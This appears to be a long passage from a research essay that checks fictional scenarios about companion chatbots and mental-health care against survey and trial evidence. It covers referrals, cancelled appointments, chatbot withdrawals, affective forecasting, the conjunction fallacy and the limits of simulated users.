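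People who use neither the chatbot nor the clinic are the hardest to reach. Teresa, who cleans offices at night in a county with no psychiatrist, will not come to a 2 p.m. workshop, and an online interview is little help if she shares a phone. The team may have to go to her at the end of a shift and pay her for the hour. Colin should be easier to find. The counselling service has his number and could contact everyone who cancelled a first appointment in the past year to ask whether they would read a short scenario about a bus driver.

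## Checking the scenarios against evidence from chatbots in use

Colin's counselling service has a record of his cancellation, and the chatbot company has one of the conversation before it. Nobody has both records, so a team can rarely check a whole scenario, but it can check each link in the scenario separately.

A link is one step of the story, rewritten as a statement about real users that could turn out to be false. Colin's story has four links: people in distress turn to a chatbot, the chatbot does not steer them towards care, they feel better afterwards, and feeling better leads some of them to cancel. For each link, the team looks for studies that measured it, then checks which system they tested and what they compared it with. Good evidence for the first three links does not support the fourth. A story made of common steps can also be rare. If each link holds for half of the people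 who reach it, only one in sixteen goes through all four.

### What people bring to a chatbot, and what it replies

The first link is well supported. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also answered a questionnaire on depressive symptoms. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms used ChatGPT more for mental health (5.7% of their conversations, against 3.1% for the others) and more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%). Colin and Riya's late-night use is therefore realistic, although insomnia, loneliness or shift work could each explain the late nights.

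On the second link, Sehgal and colleagues checked how often ChatGPT pointed people to a professional when they raised a health or mental-health matter. The rates were nearly the same, at 16.9% for people with more depressive symptoms and 16.0% for the others. These figures do not show how ChatGPT responds to talk of suicide. About 70% of the conversations were about health in general, so many may have concerned problems like rashes or knee pain, and a language model assigned the labels, which no one validated. Even so, the comparison suggests that ChatGPT did not refer people more often when they were more depressed.

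One reason may be that each message looks ordinary on its own. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could look for patterns over a longer history, such as a user who asks for support every month. They also tried to identify people with more symptoms from language alone, but their best model did little better than chance, scoring 0.591 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. About a third of the people it flagged had at least moderate symptoms, compared with a quarter of the whole sample, and it missed half of the people with symptoms that severe. A scenario in which a companion infers from a user's messages that they are depressed would require a much more accurate model.

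Companies can count users in distress on a far larger scale, but only from what those users type.

### Trials and surveys of companionship

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them all to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The groups differed in format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (anything, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one). The four outcomes were loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Care was not an outcome, so the results don't show whether participants started or stopped therapy during the trial.

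The part of the trial most closely related to access to care is its analysis of ChatGPT's messages. A language model checked each message for 18 kinds of behaviour, including advice against seeking professional help. On average, 4.2% of messages in the neutral voice and 3.3% in the engaging voice overlooked a user's distress and did not suggest contacting another person. This is relevant to Colin's second link, but the trial did not track whether people who received such messages then went to a clinic.

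Even if the researchers had asked about appointments, the trial could only have compared one version of ChatGPT with another, because everyone had a chatbot. Participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely on average and also socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. However, the researchers had assigned the type of conversation and not its length, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Friends are often the ones who tell a person to see a doctor, but a person without friends may rely on the doctor more, so socialising less could lead to either fewer or more visits to the doctor.

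A smaller trial had a better comparator. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes assigning people either to chat daily with Replika or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants over 21 days. Compared with the games, the chatbot had no overall effect on loniness, social health or human relationships, and four weeks later the games had proved more habit-forming. This suggests that, in Colin's story, an hour of any pleasant activity might have cheered him up. However, for security, the researchers asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying. Anyone who followed that instruction would not have had a conversation like Riya's, or perhaps like Colin's.

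Three or four weeks is also short for a relationship. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less interaction with other people. Of the 1,182 users in the first survey, 439 answered the second, and the researchers used a statistical correction for the missing 743. The correction depends on assumptions about why people left, and a missing reply doesn't show whether someone recovered or was too depressed to answer. Of those who answered again, 108 no longer used chatbots. They would be good people to ask about access to care, since some may have replaced the chatbot with a therapist and others with nothing.

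Researchers can avoid relying on faulty memories by using what people wrote at the time. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses large-scale social media data to estimate the long-term psychosocial effects of companion chatbots. This can reveal changes in how people write about their lives, but more cheerful posts don't show whether someone has seen a doctor.

### More care, less care, or both at once

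For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. About a third (638) used AI for their mental health at least once a week, and 511 of those had seen a mental-health professional at some point. The researchers asked these 511 people whether they had seen professionals less often, more often or about as often since they began using AI for their mental health.

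| History of counselling | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In counselling now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |

In the bottom row, twice as many people report fewer visits as report more, but this surplus comes entirely from people who have left counselling. Among people in counselling now, more report an increase than a decrease. Someone whose therapy ended because it worked sees a therapist less often, and someone who started therapy last month will say "more often" whatever part the chatbot played. The answers therefore largely reflect who is in treatment at the moment, and are not clear evidence that chatbots displaced care-seeking. The survey also has no comparator to show how often these people would have seen a therapist if they hadn't used AI.

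Half of the 83 heavy users reported fewer visits, against 24.1% of lighter users. Displacement would produce this difference, but so would people talking to a chatbot for longer after losing a therapist. Ueda and colleagues say that their data cannot show cause, and they call the changes "perceived" because people reported them from memory.

The survey would also leave out Colin if he has never seen a counsellor. He would presumably answer "never" when asked about his history and so not be asked about visits. Anyone else whom a chatbot kept from a first appointment would also be left out. Ruth, who phoned her doctor at the chatbot's suggestion, would be included as soon as she saw a mental-health professional. The 28.4% and 14.3% therefore can't be used as the displaced and added shares in the formula for net change. Most respondents also seem to have been thinking of general assistants such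 as ChatGPT, not Replika.

Young people who talk to a doctor about their mental health are more likely to have used a chatbot for advice on it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the survey which found that most young users tell no one about their use, also found that 27.7% of those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had used a chatbot this way, against 19.2% of the whole sample. After adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics, their odds of chatbot use were 1.89 times those of people who had not talked to a physician. Distress could lead teenagers to both, so this does not show that chatbots send them to doctors. It is also unknown which came first, because the survey asked whether they had ever used a chatbot this way but only about recent talks with a physician.

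*AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a survey of Saudi women, found that those who used AI more were less inclined to seek professional help. The sample was much smaller than planned, and women who already disliked the idea of therapy may have turned to AI for that reason. The survey also measured intentions to seek help, not whether the women made appointments.

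Many people use chatbots for mental health support while also seeing a therapist. All participants in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* had used chatbots for this purpose, and 42.2% were in psychological treatment at the time. Of those in treatment, 64% had not told their therapist about the chatbot, so the therapist may not know that it is giving advice on the same problem.

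Users' own accounts add details that surveys leave out. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a person with ADHD who had been going through life "unassisted" and now uses ChatGPT to organise scattered thoughts and explain them to other people. This person apparently had no care for the chatbot to displace, and practice at explaining their thoughts might even help them talk to a doctor one day. The account also mentions "a kind of dependency". Although it comes from a real person, it is one case, so it can only support a possibility, as a fictional scenario does.

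Research is thinnest on when a user should move from the chatbot to a person. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) observes that earlier work only partly explains how users distinguish situations that call for everyday support from those that need human care. In November, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) noted that comparatively little is known about how people with suicidal thoughts, delusions or mania use AI, although a delay in reaching care could harm them the most.

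### Chatbots built to bring people into care

Researchers have measured service use more directly for another kind of chatbot, designed to get people into treatment. Habicht and colleagues (2024) studied one on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies, the English service for anxiety and depression. Visitors answer the chatbot's questions, and it fills in and sends their applications. The service calls this a self-referral, and unlike a chatbot's referral, it means the person has applied.

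The study covered 129,400 patients at 28 services. According to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental-health research, 14 services used the chatbot, and the researchers matched them with 14 that used an online form, based on earlier referral numbers, recovery rates and waiting times. Applications rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. If applications at the chatbot services would have risen by 6% anyway, the chatbot increased them by about 8%. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, by Limbic, the company that makes the chatbot, reports larger rises among ethnic minorities (29%) and non-binary people (179%).

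This is good evidence that the chatbots led more people to seek care, though a randomised trial would be stronger, because services that choose to install a chatbot may also be trying harder to attract patients in other ways. Applying also doesn't guarantee an appointment, and more applications could lengthen the queue if the service doesn't hire more staff.

A trial from the same year was smaller but randomised. In *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues recruited 205 people who were not in treatment and whom an online screening had identified as having an eating disorder. Their chatbot had four components that they could switch on or off for each participant: information about eating disorders, a motivational conversation, personalised recommendations of services, and repeated check-ins with reminders. They asked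 participants about their use of mental-health services over the following 14 weeks.

Only the repeated check-ins made people more likely to report using a service. Participants found the chatbot more helpful when it recommended services or talked about motivation, but neither component significantly affected reported use. A team that asks users whether a referral was helpful could therefore choose the wrong feature. Riya's crisis card is a single, impersonal recommendation, and the trial gives some reason to think that asking her about it again a few days later would matter more than rewording it. However, 205 people is a small sample for separating four effects, so the trial may have missed an effect of the recommendations.

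Later work has partly moved from guiding people to treatment towards providing some of it. WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* (2025) describes plans by Fitzsimmons-Craft's team to test a chatbot that delivers self-guided cognitive behavioural therapy to about 800 people who are not in treatment. The team wants to find which components best reduce symptoms and which order keeps people engaged. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports on an Australian randomised trial of a chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. The researchers set out to measure motivation for change or treatment as well as symptoms. Measuring motivation comes close to answering whether Riya would still want her appointment in week nine, but a motivated patient can still give up on a long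 queue.

These results may not carry over to companions. A person who opens the NHS chatbot has already recognised a need and found the service, and only has to apply. Participants in the eating-disorder trial had filled in a screening questionnaire. Riya has done none of this when she opens her app, and wants somebody to talk to. People also need the NHS chatbot only until they have applied, whereas a companion is meant to be used again the next day. A companion could borrow the check-ins and ask Riya on Monday whether she had rung anyone. She might welcome the question as she would from a friend, or she might switch to a companion that asks fewer questions.

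### When the chatbot goes away

If a chatbot displaces care, some people should return to care when it is removed. A withdrawal can therefore act as a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes some people's access to the chatbot but not others'.

Slingshot AI withdrew its well-being app, Ash, from Britain in January 2026 because it was unsure how regulators would classify the app. Ash had clinical safeguards that most companion chatbots lack, but people used it for emotional support. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) asked former users where they had since turned for support, allowing several answers. General AI tools were the most common answer (40.4%), followed by friends, family or a partner (33.7%), while 30.1% said they had not sought support. Fewer had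 turned to a private therapist or counsellor (16.5%) or NHS services (14.9%), and only 8.1% and 4.9% respectively said they relied on these most.

Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the withdrawal "was not associated with a redirection to human-led mental health services". The survey can't show this, because it did not measure how many people were seeing a professional before January. After the withdrawal, between 64 and 122 of the 389 people who answered (16% to 31%) had turned to a therapist or the NHS, depending on how many used both. That share would be a considerable increase if it had been 10% before the withdrawal, but a fall if it had been 35%.

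There are other reasons for caution. Only 5.3% of the people invited took part, and they had used Ash for a median of ten sessions, compared with two for those who didn't take part. Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot, which, as they acknowledge, has a financial and reputational interest in the findings.

The survey is more informative about why people chose the replacement. Of the 157 who turned to general AI, 78.3% gave instant access as a reason and 73.9% gave cost, but only 18.5% thought it more helpful than the alternatives. These answers are consistent with users who would take an appointment if one were immediately available at no charge. Stamatis and colleagues suggest following people over time and comparing them with users in countries that kept the app. Such a study could detect displacement, provided it began before the app was withdrawn.

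The table sets these studies side by side, with the step of access to care that each one measures.

| Study | System | Comparator | Outcome | Step measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | Other versions of ChatGPT | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | None |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Replika | Word games | Loneliness, social health, relationships | None |
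| *Living with AI Companions* | Character.AI | Users with less companionship | Well-being, interaction with people | None |
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT | Users with fewer symptoms | Replies that point to a professional | Finding a service, on the chatbot's side only |
| Ueda and colleagues | Mostly general AI | None | Remembered change in visits | Being seen, continuing |
| McBain and colleagues | Any AI chatbot | Young people who had not talked to a physician | Chatbot use for mental health | Being seen, in unknown order |
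| *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* | Any AI chatbot | None | Telling a therapist about the chatbot | Being seen |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Ash, a well-being app | None | Support used after withdrawal | Deciding to seek help, making contact |
| Habicht and colleagues | Referral chatbot | Matched services with an online form | Applications for therapy | Making contact |
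| Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues | Referral chatbot | The same chatbot without a component | Reported use of services | Making contact, being seen |

The two studies at the bottom of the table have both a comparator and a measure of service use, but neither is about a companion chatbot.

### Vincent and the companions that changed

Three well-known companions have changed or disappeared in recent years, as Vincent did in the story that philosophers, engineers and designers discussed. In 2023 Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role-play, and many users felt that they had lost the partner they knew. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, then brought it back for a time, but only for paying users. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would end developers' access to the model in February. In November 2025 Character.AI limited how minors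 could use its chatbots.

The story got the attachment right. Jen knows that Vincent is software and worries about him anyway. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), people often experience the loss or alteration of a companion as a bereavement rather than a routine update. One engineer who read the story had said that a chatbot's apparent emotions were enough to create attachment. Another thought that Vincent's real purpose was to keep Jen mentally stable, and GPT-4o's users similarly called it a therapist substitute. Vincent, who is old-fashioned and needs major updates, now also resembles a model that a company is about to retire.

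The readers were less successful at explaining why Vincent had gone. They looked mostly for his motives, such as teaching Jen to be less dependent. "It's not up to her. It's up to him," one designer said. In all three real cases, a company made the decision. Vincent also falls silent, whereas Replika and ChatGPT kept talking in what users felt was a different personality. Jen waits alone, but GPT-4o's users protested together and got it back for a while. Jen also comforts Vincent, so when he goes she loses a duty as much as a source of support.

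Character.AI's limit differs most from the story because it depended on the user's age. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found that some users supported protection for minors but objected to an abrupt, total restriction, which was hardest on people who used the chatbot to help them cope. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes the intense grief of a user who had relied on a Character.AI chatbot to ease loneliness and could no longer reach it. Other young users may have kept their access, since *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that people could easily get around the company's restrictions by giving a false age.

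All this evidence is about feelings and coping, so it can't show whether anyone went to a doctor afterwards. To find out, researchers could compare how often 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds used counselling before and after November 2025, when only the younger group was supposed to lose the chats. False ages would blur the difference, and because 18-year-olds often move to adult services, researchers would need the earlier figures to account for existing differences between the groups. A comparison of paying users, who got GPT-4o back, with other users, who didn't, would be harder to interpret because people who can afford a subscription may also find it easier to pay for a therapist.

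The story's resemblance to these events is weak evidence of foresight because it was noticed afterwards. Many stories are available, and people remember the ones that fit. If 100 design fictions about chatbots each had an independent 5% chance of resembling some later event by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Vincent's silence could also match a server failure, a bankruptcy or a new age limit, and his readers offered so many explanations that one was likely to seem right later.

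Much of what the story got right was already happening when it was written. Minha Lee and colleagues open their paper with a man who had married a hologram, and they name Replika as a chatbot that people bond with. *Home Stretch*, from Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, reports that Vincent had been a real chatbot in Lee's doctoral research, and that people felt more compassion towards themselves after talking to him. Drawing on what the writer had seen is a good way to write such a story, but the story did not forecast these things, because it described what already existed.

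Lee and colleagues did not claim to predict anything. To count as a forecast, the story would have needed a claim in 2022 that could later prove wrong, for example that a company would withdraw a popular companion within five years and more of its users would then seek counselling. Comparing the story with real events is more useful for finding what it left out. The next version of Jen's story should include the company, a second chatbot she could switch to, and whether she tells her doctor.

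### A verdict on each link

In the table below, "supported" means that data from real users agree with the link as worded, though the rest of the story may still be false. "Contradicted" means that the data show the opposite of what the link predicts, or no difference where it predicts one.

| Link | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People with more depressive symptoms take more of their distress to a chatbot, and more often at night | Supported | ChatGPT histories |
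| The chatbot points people with more symptoms to professionals more often | Contradicted for ChatGPT | Nearly equal rates, 16.9% and 16.0% |
| Users feel better after a talk | Supported by their own reports | 51% of companion users in the Elon University survey |
| Weeks of talking leave users less lonely than another pastime would | Contradicted in one trial | Replika against word games |
| Colin cancels because he feels better | Unmeasured | Some users report fewer visits, for unknown reasons |
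| Ruth phones her doctor because a companion suggested it | Unmeasured | Evidence only from referral chatbots |
| A single crisis card brings Riya to a counsellor | Unmeasured | In a referral chatbot, repeated check-ins helped and recommendations had no clear effect |
| Riya hides her distress after she sees the card | Unmeasured | Secrecy is common, but its link to warnings is unknown |
| Riya's mother puts off calling the doctor | Unmeasured | No data on parents' decisions |
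| Riya cancels after nine weeks on a waiting list | Unmeasured | The waiting-list trial concerns a clinical chatbot |
| Patients keep the chatbot secret from their therapist | Supported | 64% of users in treatment |
| Losing a chatbot sends its users to professionals | Unmeasured | The Ash survey has no figures from before |
| A walk-in session closes because chatbot users stop coming | Unmeasured | No data on services |

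The evidence is strongest for what happens while people are talking to the chatbot and weakest for whether they go on to get care. None of the trials or surveys above follows similar people with and without a companion chatbot to compare how many get professional care. They therefore can't show whether companion chatbots increase care-seeking, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

The surveys can't show how long people delay seeking care because they don't record when a person first needed help or first contacted a service. Someone who sees a therapist after a year of talking to a chatbot counts as being in treatment, just like someone who went in the first week. The surveys also rarely connect a change in visits with how ill the person was.

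Some of this evidence would be easy to collect. The counselling service already texts Colin a link for cancelling his appointment. On the linked page, it could ask why he no longer needs the appointment and include "I talked to a chatbot" among the answers. His answer would not prove that he would have come if he hadn't used the chatbot, but it would give the service information it currently lacks.

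## Why scenarios mispredict users, products and services

Suppose the counselling service adds that question to its cancellation page, and after a year almost nobody has ticked "I talked to a chatbot". Colin's story was possible, but it was a poor forecast. The team would like to know why before it writes another story.

Rahwan and colleagues describe three threats to the prospective validity of experiments on future technology. The same threats apply to written scenarios.

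- People who take part in a study may not behave as real users will. A man who reads Colin's story may be sure that he would have kept the appointment, then cancel his own.
- The technology in the story may differ from the one people get. Twenty years ago, researchers asked the public how comfortable they would be with using nanotechnology to improve their minds, and nanotechnology then developed in other directions. In a story about care, the chatbot might remember Colin's appointment when the real one would have lost it.
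- Society may change around the technology. The coronavirus pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots, for example. A referral that leads to a counsellor this year may lead to a closed office next year, although the app is the same.

When the chatbot already exists, the threat from the technology shrinks most, because the team can open the app and look. The threat from participants shrinks somewhat. Existing users know what an hour's chat at midnight feels like, though they may still have to guess what they would do about an appointment they have never had. The social threat shrinks only for stories set in the present, and is unchanged for a notice dated two years from now.

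A scenario about a chatbot already in use is probably most accurate on the day the team finishes checking it, and becomes less accurate after that. By contrast, Rahwan and colleagues hope that findings from experiments on future technologies, which can't yet be compared with real use, will become accurate later.

### Guessing how someone will feel

When Colin taps the cancellation link on Wednesday, he is predicting that he will still feel better on Friday. Psychologists call this kind of prediction an affective forecast, and people often get it wrong.

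The best-known evidence comes from *Immune neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998). In its six studies, people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as a break-up, an election defeat or a rejection by an employer. Gilbert and colleagues argued that people made this error because they were mostly unaware of the mental defences that would help them recover.

Levine, Lench and colleagues later calculated an effect size for each of the six in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012). The effect size is the gap between predicted and actual feeling, divided by how much people's ratings vary. An effect size of 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The six ranged from −0.10 for break-ups, which is no overestimate, to 1.06 for rejection by an employer. Across 84 studies with 9,870 participants, the average was 0.55. But the size of the error depended heavily on what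 the researchers asked after the event and when they asked it.

| Question about actual feelings | Asked at once | Asked later |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the value of 0.80 differed reliably from zero. Levine and colleagues argue that part of the error comes from the method. People who have just imagined an election defeat take "How will you feel in general?" to mean "How will you feel about the defeat?" A few weeks later, a researcher asks how they feel in general without mentioning the election, so their prediction and their later report answer different questions.

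A team could easily make this mistake with Colin. Readers who have just finished the Wednesday night scene will still have it in mind when they judge how he feels on Friday. But by Friday Colin may not be thinking about the chat at all, because he has had a bad shift and a letter from his ex-wife's solicitor. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment in which football fans predicted more accurately how a result would affect them after considering what else would be on their minds. The facilitator can likewise ask readers what else happens to Colin that week before asking how he feels at the end of it.

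People forecast their everyday feelings better than the older studies suggest. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people each evening how they would feel the next day, then asked them nine times during that day how they felt. People could tell which days would be better or worse than their usual. They overestimated their negative feelings by about 6 points out of 100 for the next day, but by 16 points for the coming week. The error in the daily forecasts of negative feelings disappeared when the researchers compared them with how people said, at the end of the day, that it had been.

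In a second study, 69 people each morning named the event they were least looking forward to. They expected it to be slightly worse than it was, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and the error was about twice as large for anxiety. A first counselling appointment could well be such an event. If so, a person who cancels out of dread is probably missing something a little less unpleasant than they expect, and a reader who imagines the appointment may also exaggerate the dread.

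People have underestimated how much companion chatbots would comfort them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports an April 2023 experiment in which 54 people predicted how lonely they would feel after talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes. They felt less lonely than they had predicted (34 against 44 on a 100-point scale, effect size 0.47). A year later, people who only imagined a week of such chats predicted an average fall in loneliness of 4.4 points per session, while people who had the chats reported a fall of 5.9. The difference was small (effect size 0.10).

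The paper suggests that ChatGPT had raised expectations in the meantime. This would fit the idea that people predict better once they know a product, but the evidence is weak because the later experiment used a newer model, a different measure and separate groups for predicting and experiencing. Still, a team should expect some participants who have never used a companion to underrate Colin's relief, and therefore both the risk that he cancels and the help he might get while waiting.

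### Saying and doing

People who correctly predict their feelings may still not do what they intend. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 on the same kind of scale as above, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. A scenario or a new crisis message that makes readers much keener to see a doctor should therefore have a smaller effect on how many go, and perhaps none.

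The gap between intention and action looks far larger in *Predictors of help-seeking behaviour in people with mental health problems*, a three-year community study. In it, 84.7% of people with mental health problems said they would seek professional help for a serious one, but only 19.9% sought help.

People who said "I would ring someone" were predicting what they would do about a *serious* problem, and many may never have thought theirs was serious, so it would be wrong to conclude that about three-quarters of them were fooling themselves. As in the forecasting studies, they predicted one thing and the researchers measured another. Asking readers what they would do in Riya's place risks the same mismatch, because readers know the story is about depression, while Riya thinks she is tired and that swimming has become boring.

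In the same study, the strongest predictor of seeking help was how badly people's problems interfered with their daily lives, and earlier intentions to seek help added nothing to the statistical model. Many people may seek help for mundane reasons, as Colin does when he rings because he has missed two stops on his route and is afraid of losing his job. Writers tend to give characters a change of heart instead, such as when a kind sentence from the chatbot overcomes their shame.

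Intentions do have some predictive value, however. *Ready, Willing and Able?* followed people with untreated depressive symptoms and found that those who intended to seek help were more likely to do so. Its models explained 22–23% of the variation in who sought help. A reader's "I would go" is therefore weak evidence of what that reader would do, and even weaker evidence of what Colin would do.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

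Colin was a divorced bus driver with a cancellation link on his phone because a story about "a user" would have been useless. But each detail that makes him easier to believe in also makes the story less probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

In a scenario where a chat with his companion chatbot makes Colin feel better and he cancels his appointment, the chat makes the cancellation easier to understand. But the two events together cannot be more probable than the cancellation alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which he cancels.

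People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one part of it alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, to 142 students. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. Those who estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the United States would break off relations with it gave higher figures than those who estimated the chance of a break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, just as a conversation with a companion chatbot can supply a reason for what a character does in a design fiction.

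Some people who judged Linda's description may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the error becomes much less common when researchers ask how many people out of 100 fit each description. A team can use that wording with its own readers.

The effect of several details is easy to calculate. In the helpful version of Riya's story, suppose that each of these links has an 80% chance of holding, whatever happens with the others:

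1. The app recognises her message as a risk and shows the card.
2. She rereads the message the next morning.
3. She decides to show it to someone.
4. The school counsellor is in at lunchtime.
5. The counsellor has a free place.

Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The probability that every step so far has happened falls to 64% after the second step, 51% after the third, 41% after the fourth and about 33% after the fifth. The whole story will therefore probably not happen, even though each step is likely.

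Real links are seldom independent. For example, a school whose counsellor is in at lunchtime may also have free places. The whole story could be as likely as 80% if the same favourable circumstances made all five links hold together, but it could never happen if each link failed in a different fifth of cases. The team can't tell from the five separate figures which case is closer to the truth, so it has to ask how likely each step is given the steps before it.

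There is still a good argument for keeping the detail. Rahwan and colleagues warn that participants fill gaps in a short description themselves, sometimes from science fiction they know, so each responds to a different future. The team can use the full story to discuss what Riya needs, and ask for any estimate with a question that leaves the story out, such as "Of 100 pupils who see this card, how many will talk to an adult within a week?"

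### What people type, and what writers have them type

Invented dialogue has its own version of this problem, since the writer controls both sides of the conversation.

The best evidence of how much this matters is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as see a GP or go to an emergency department. Some used a language model, while a control group used any other method they liked, including online searches and their own judgement.

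People who used a language model chose no better than people who didn't, although the same kind of model did well on standard tests of medical knowledge, which involve no user. The researchers found that users often didn't know which facts to give the model, that small differences in wording produced very different answers, and that users struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and saw participants leave out facts or get them wrong, and models give misleading information. They concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations had not predicted these problems.

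A writer who invents a dialogue is much like a simulated user. The writer knows that Riya is depressed, so Riya tells the chatbot about the swimming, the lunches and the hopelessness in one message, and the chatbot has everything it needs to respond well. A real 17-year-old might mention the swimming in February and the lunches in March, and express the hopelessness in a joke about a television character. A scenario can therefore fail because the user is too articulate, even if every chatbot reply is authentic.

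Language models that simulate users make related mistakes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the systems under test succeeded more often than they did with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that success rates on retail tasks differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations matched real users worst for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Neither paper is about emotional support, but despair is probably at least as hard to imitate as a retail customer's request.

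The Oxford trial has limits as evidence about companions. It tested medical advice, and Colin isn't asking his chatbot which level of care he needs. After a year of conversations, a companion may have information that he would never think to give a medical adviser, or it may not respond to his symptoms at all. The participants were also acting out a doctor's scenario, and a person with a real headache might try harder. Models have improved since the trial, and one that asks better questions could make up for some of what users leave out. The finding that applies best to companions is that researchers can't work out how a conversation will go by testing the chatbot alone.

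The easiest remedy is to describe Riya's situation to several people without showing them her lines, have them type to the real app, and replace the invented dialogue with what they wrote. As in any session about suicide, the participants should be adults who are well, so their messages will still be an imitation of what someone in Riya's situation would write.

### The chatbot changes after the script is finished

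A scenario that describes a chatbot accurately can also become outdated when the chatbot changes. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* shows how much a companion can change in a year, since the researchers rebuilt theirs between April 2023 and April 2024 and used the name Jessie for both versions.

| | April 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A version of GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
| Manner | Upbeat and very talkative | Caring and friendly, less enthusiastic |
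| Memory | The last 40 messages | Recent messages and a summary of what it had learned about the user |
| After two minutes of silence | Nothing | Checks in with the user |

The chatbot's memory would matter a great deal in Colin's story. After every ten messages from the user, the model wrote a summary of no more than 200 words and dropped whatever seemed least relevant. If Colin mentions on Monday that he has an appointment on Friday, the summary may still include it on Wednesday, so the chatbot can ask what he hopes to get from it, or the model may have kept his divorce and his favourite football team instead. A writer can't know which without trying the chatbot, nor can a reader of published research if the description leaves out memory. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* mentions a trial in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting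 with another person did, but it was unclear whether the chatbot remembered anything between days.

The same 2024 version had a filter that users would not have seen. The researchers replaced any message the filter flagged with "[Harmful content]" before the model received it, to avoid losing access to GPT-4 over explicit language. If a company's filter worked this way and also caught talk of suicide, the chatbot would never receive Riya's mention of it, the most important sentence in her story.

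A company can change a chatbot's effect on users overnight, without changing the model, by editing written instructions that users never see. In one experiment, 1,381 people talked for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4 but given different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points out of 100 with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant, but did not fall with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, sums and unit conversion. Users rated how heard they felt at 71 for the companion and 25 for the assistant. They gave these ratings right after the chat, so the results don't show how either chatbot would affect a user's decision to keep a medical appointment.

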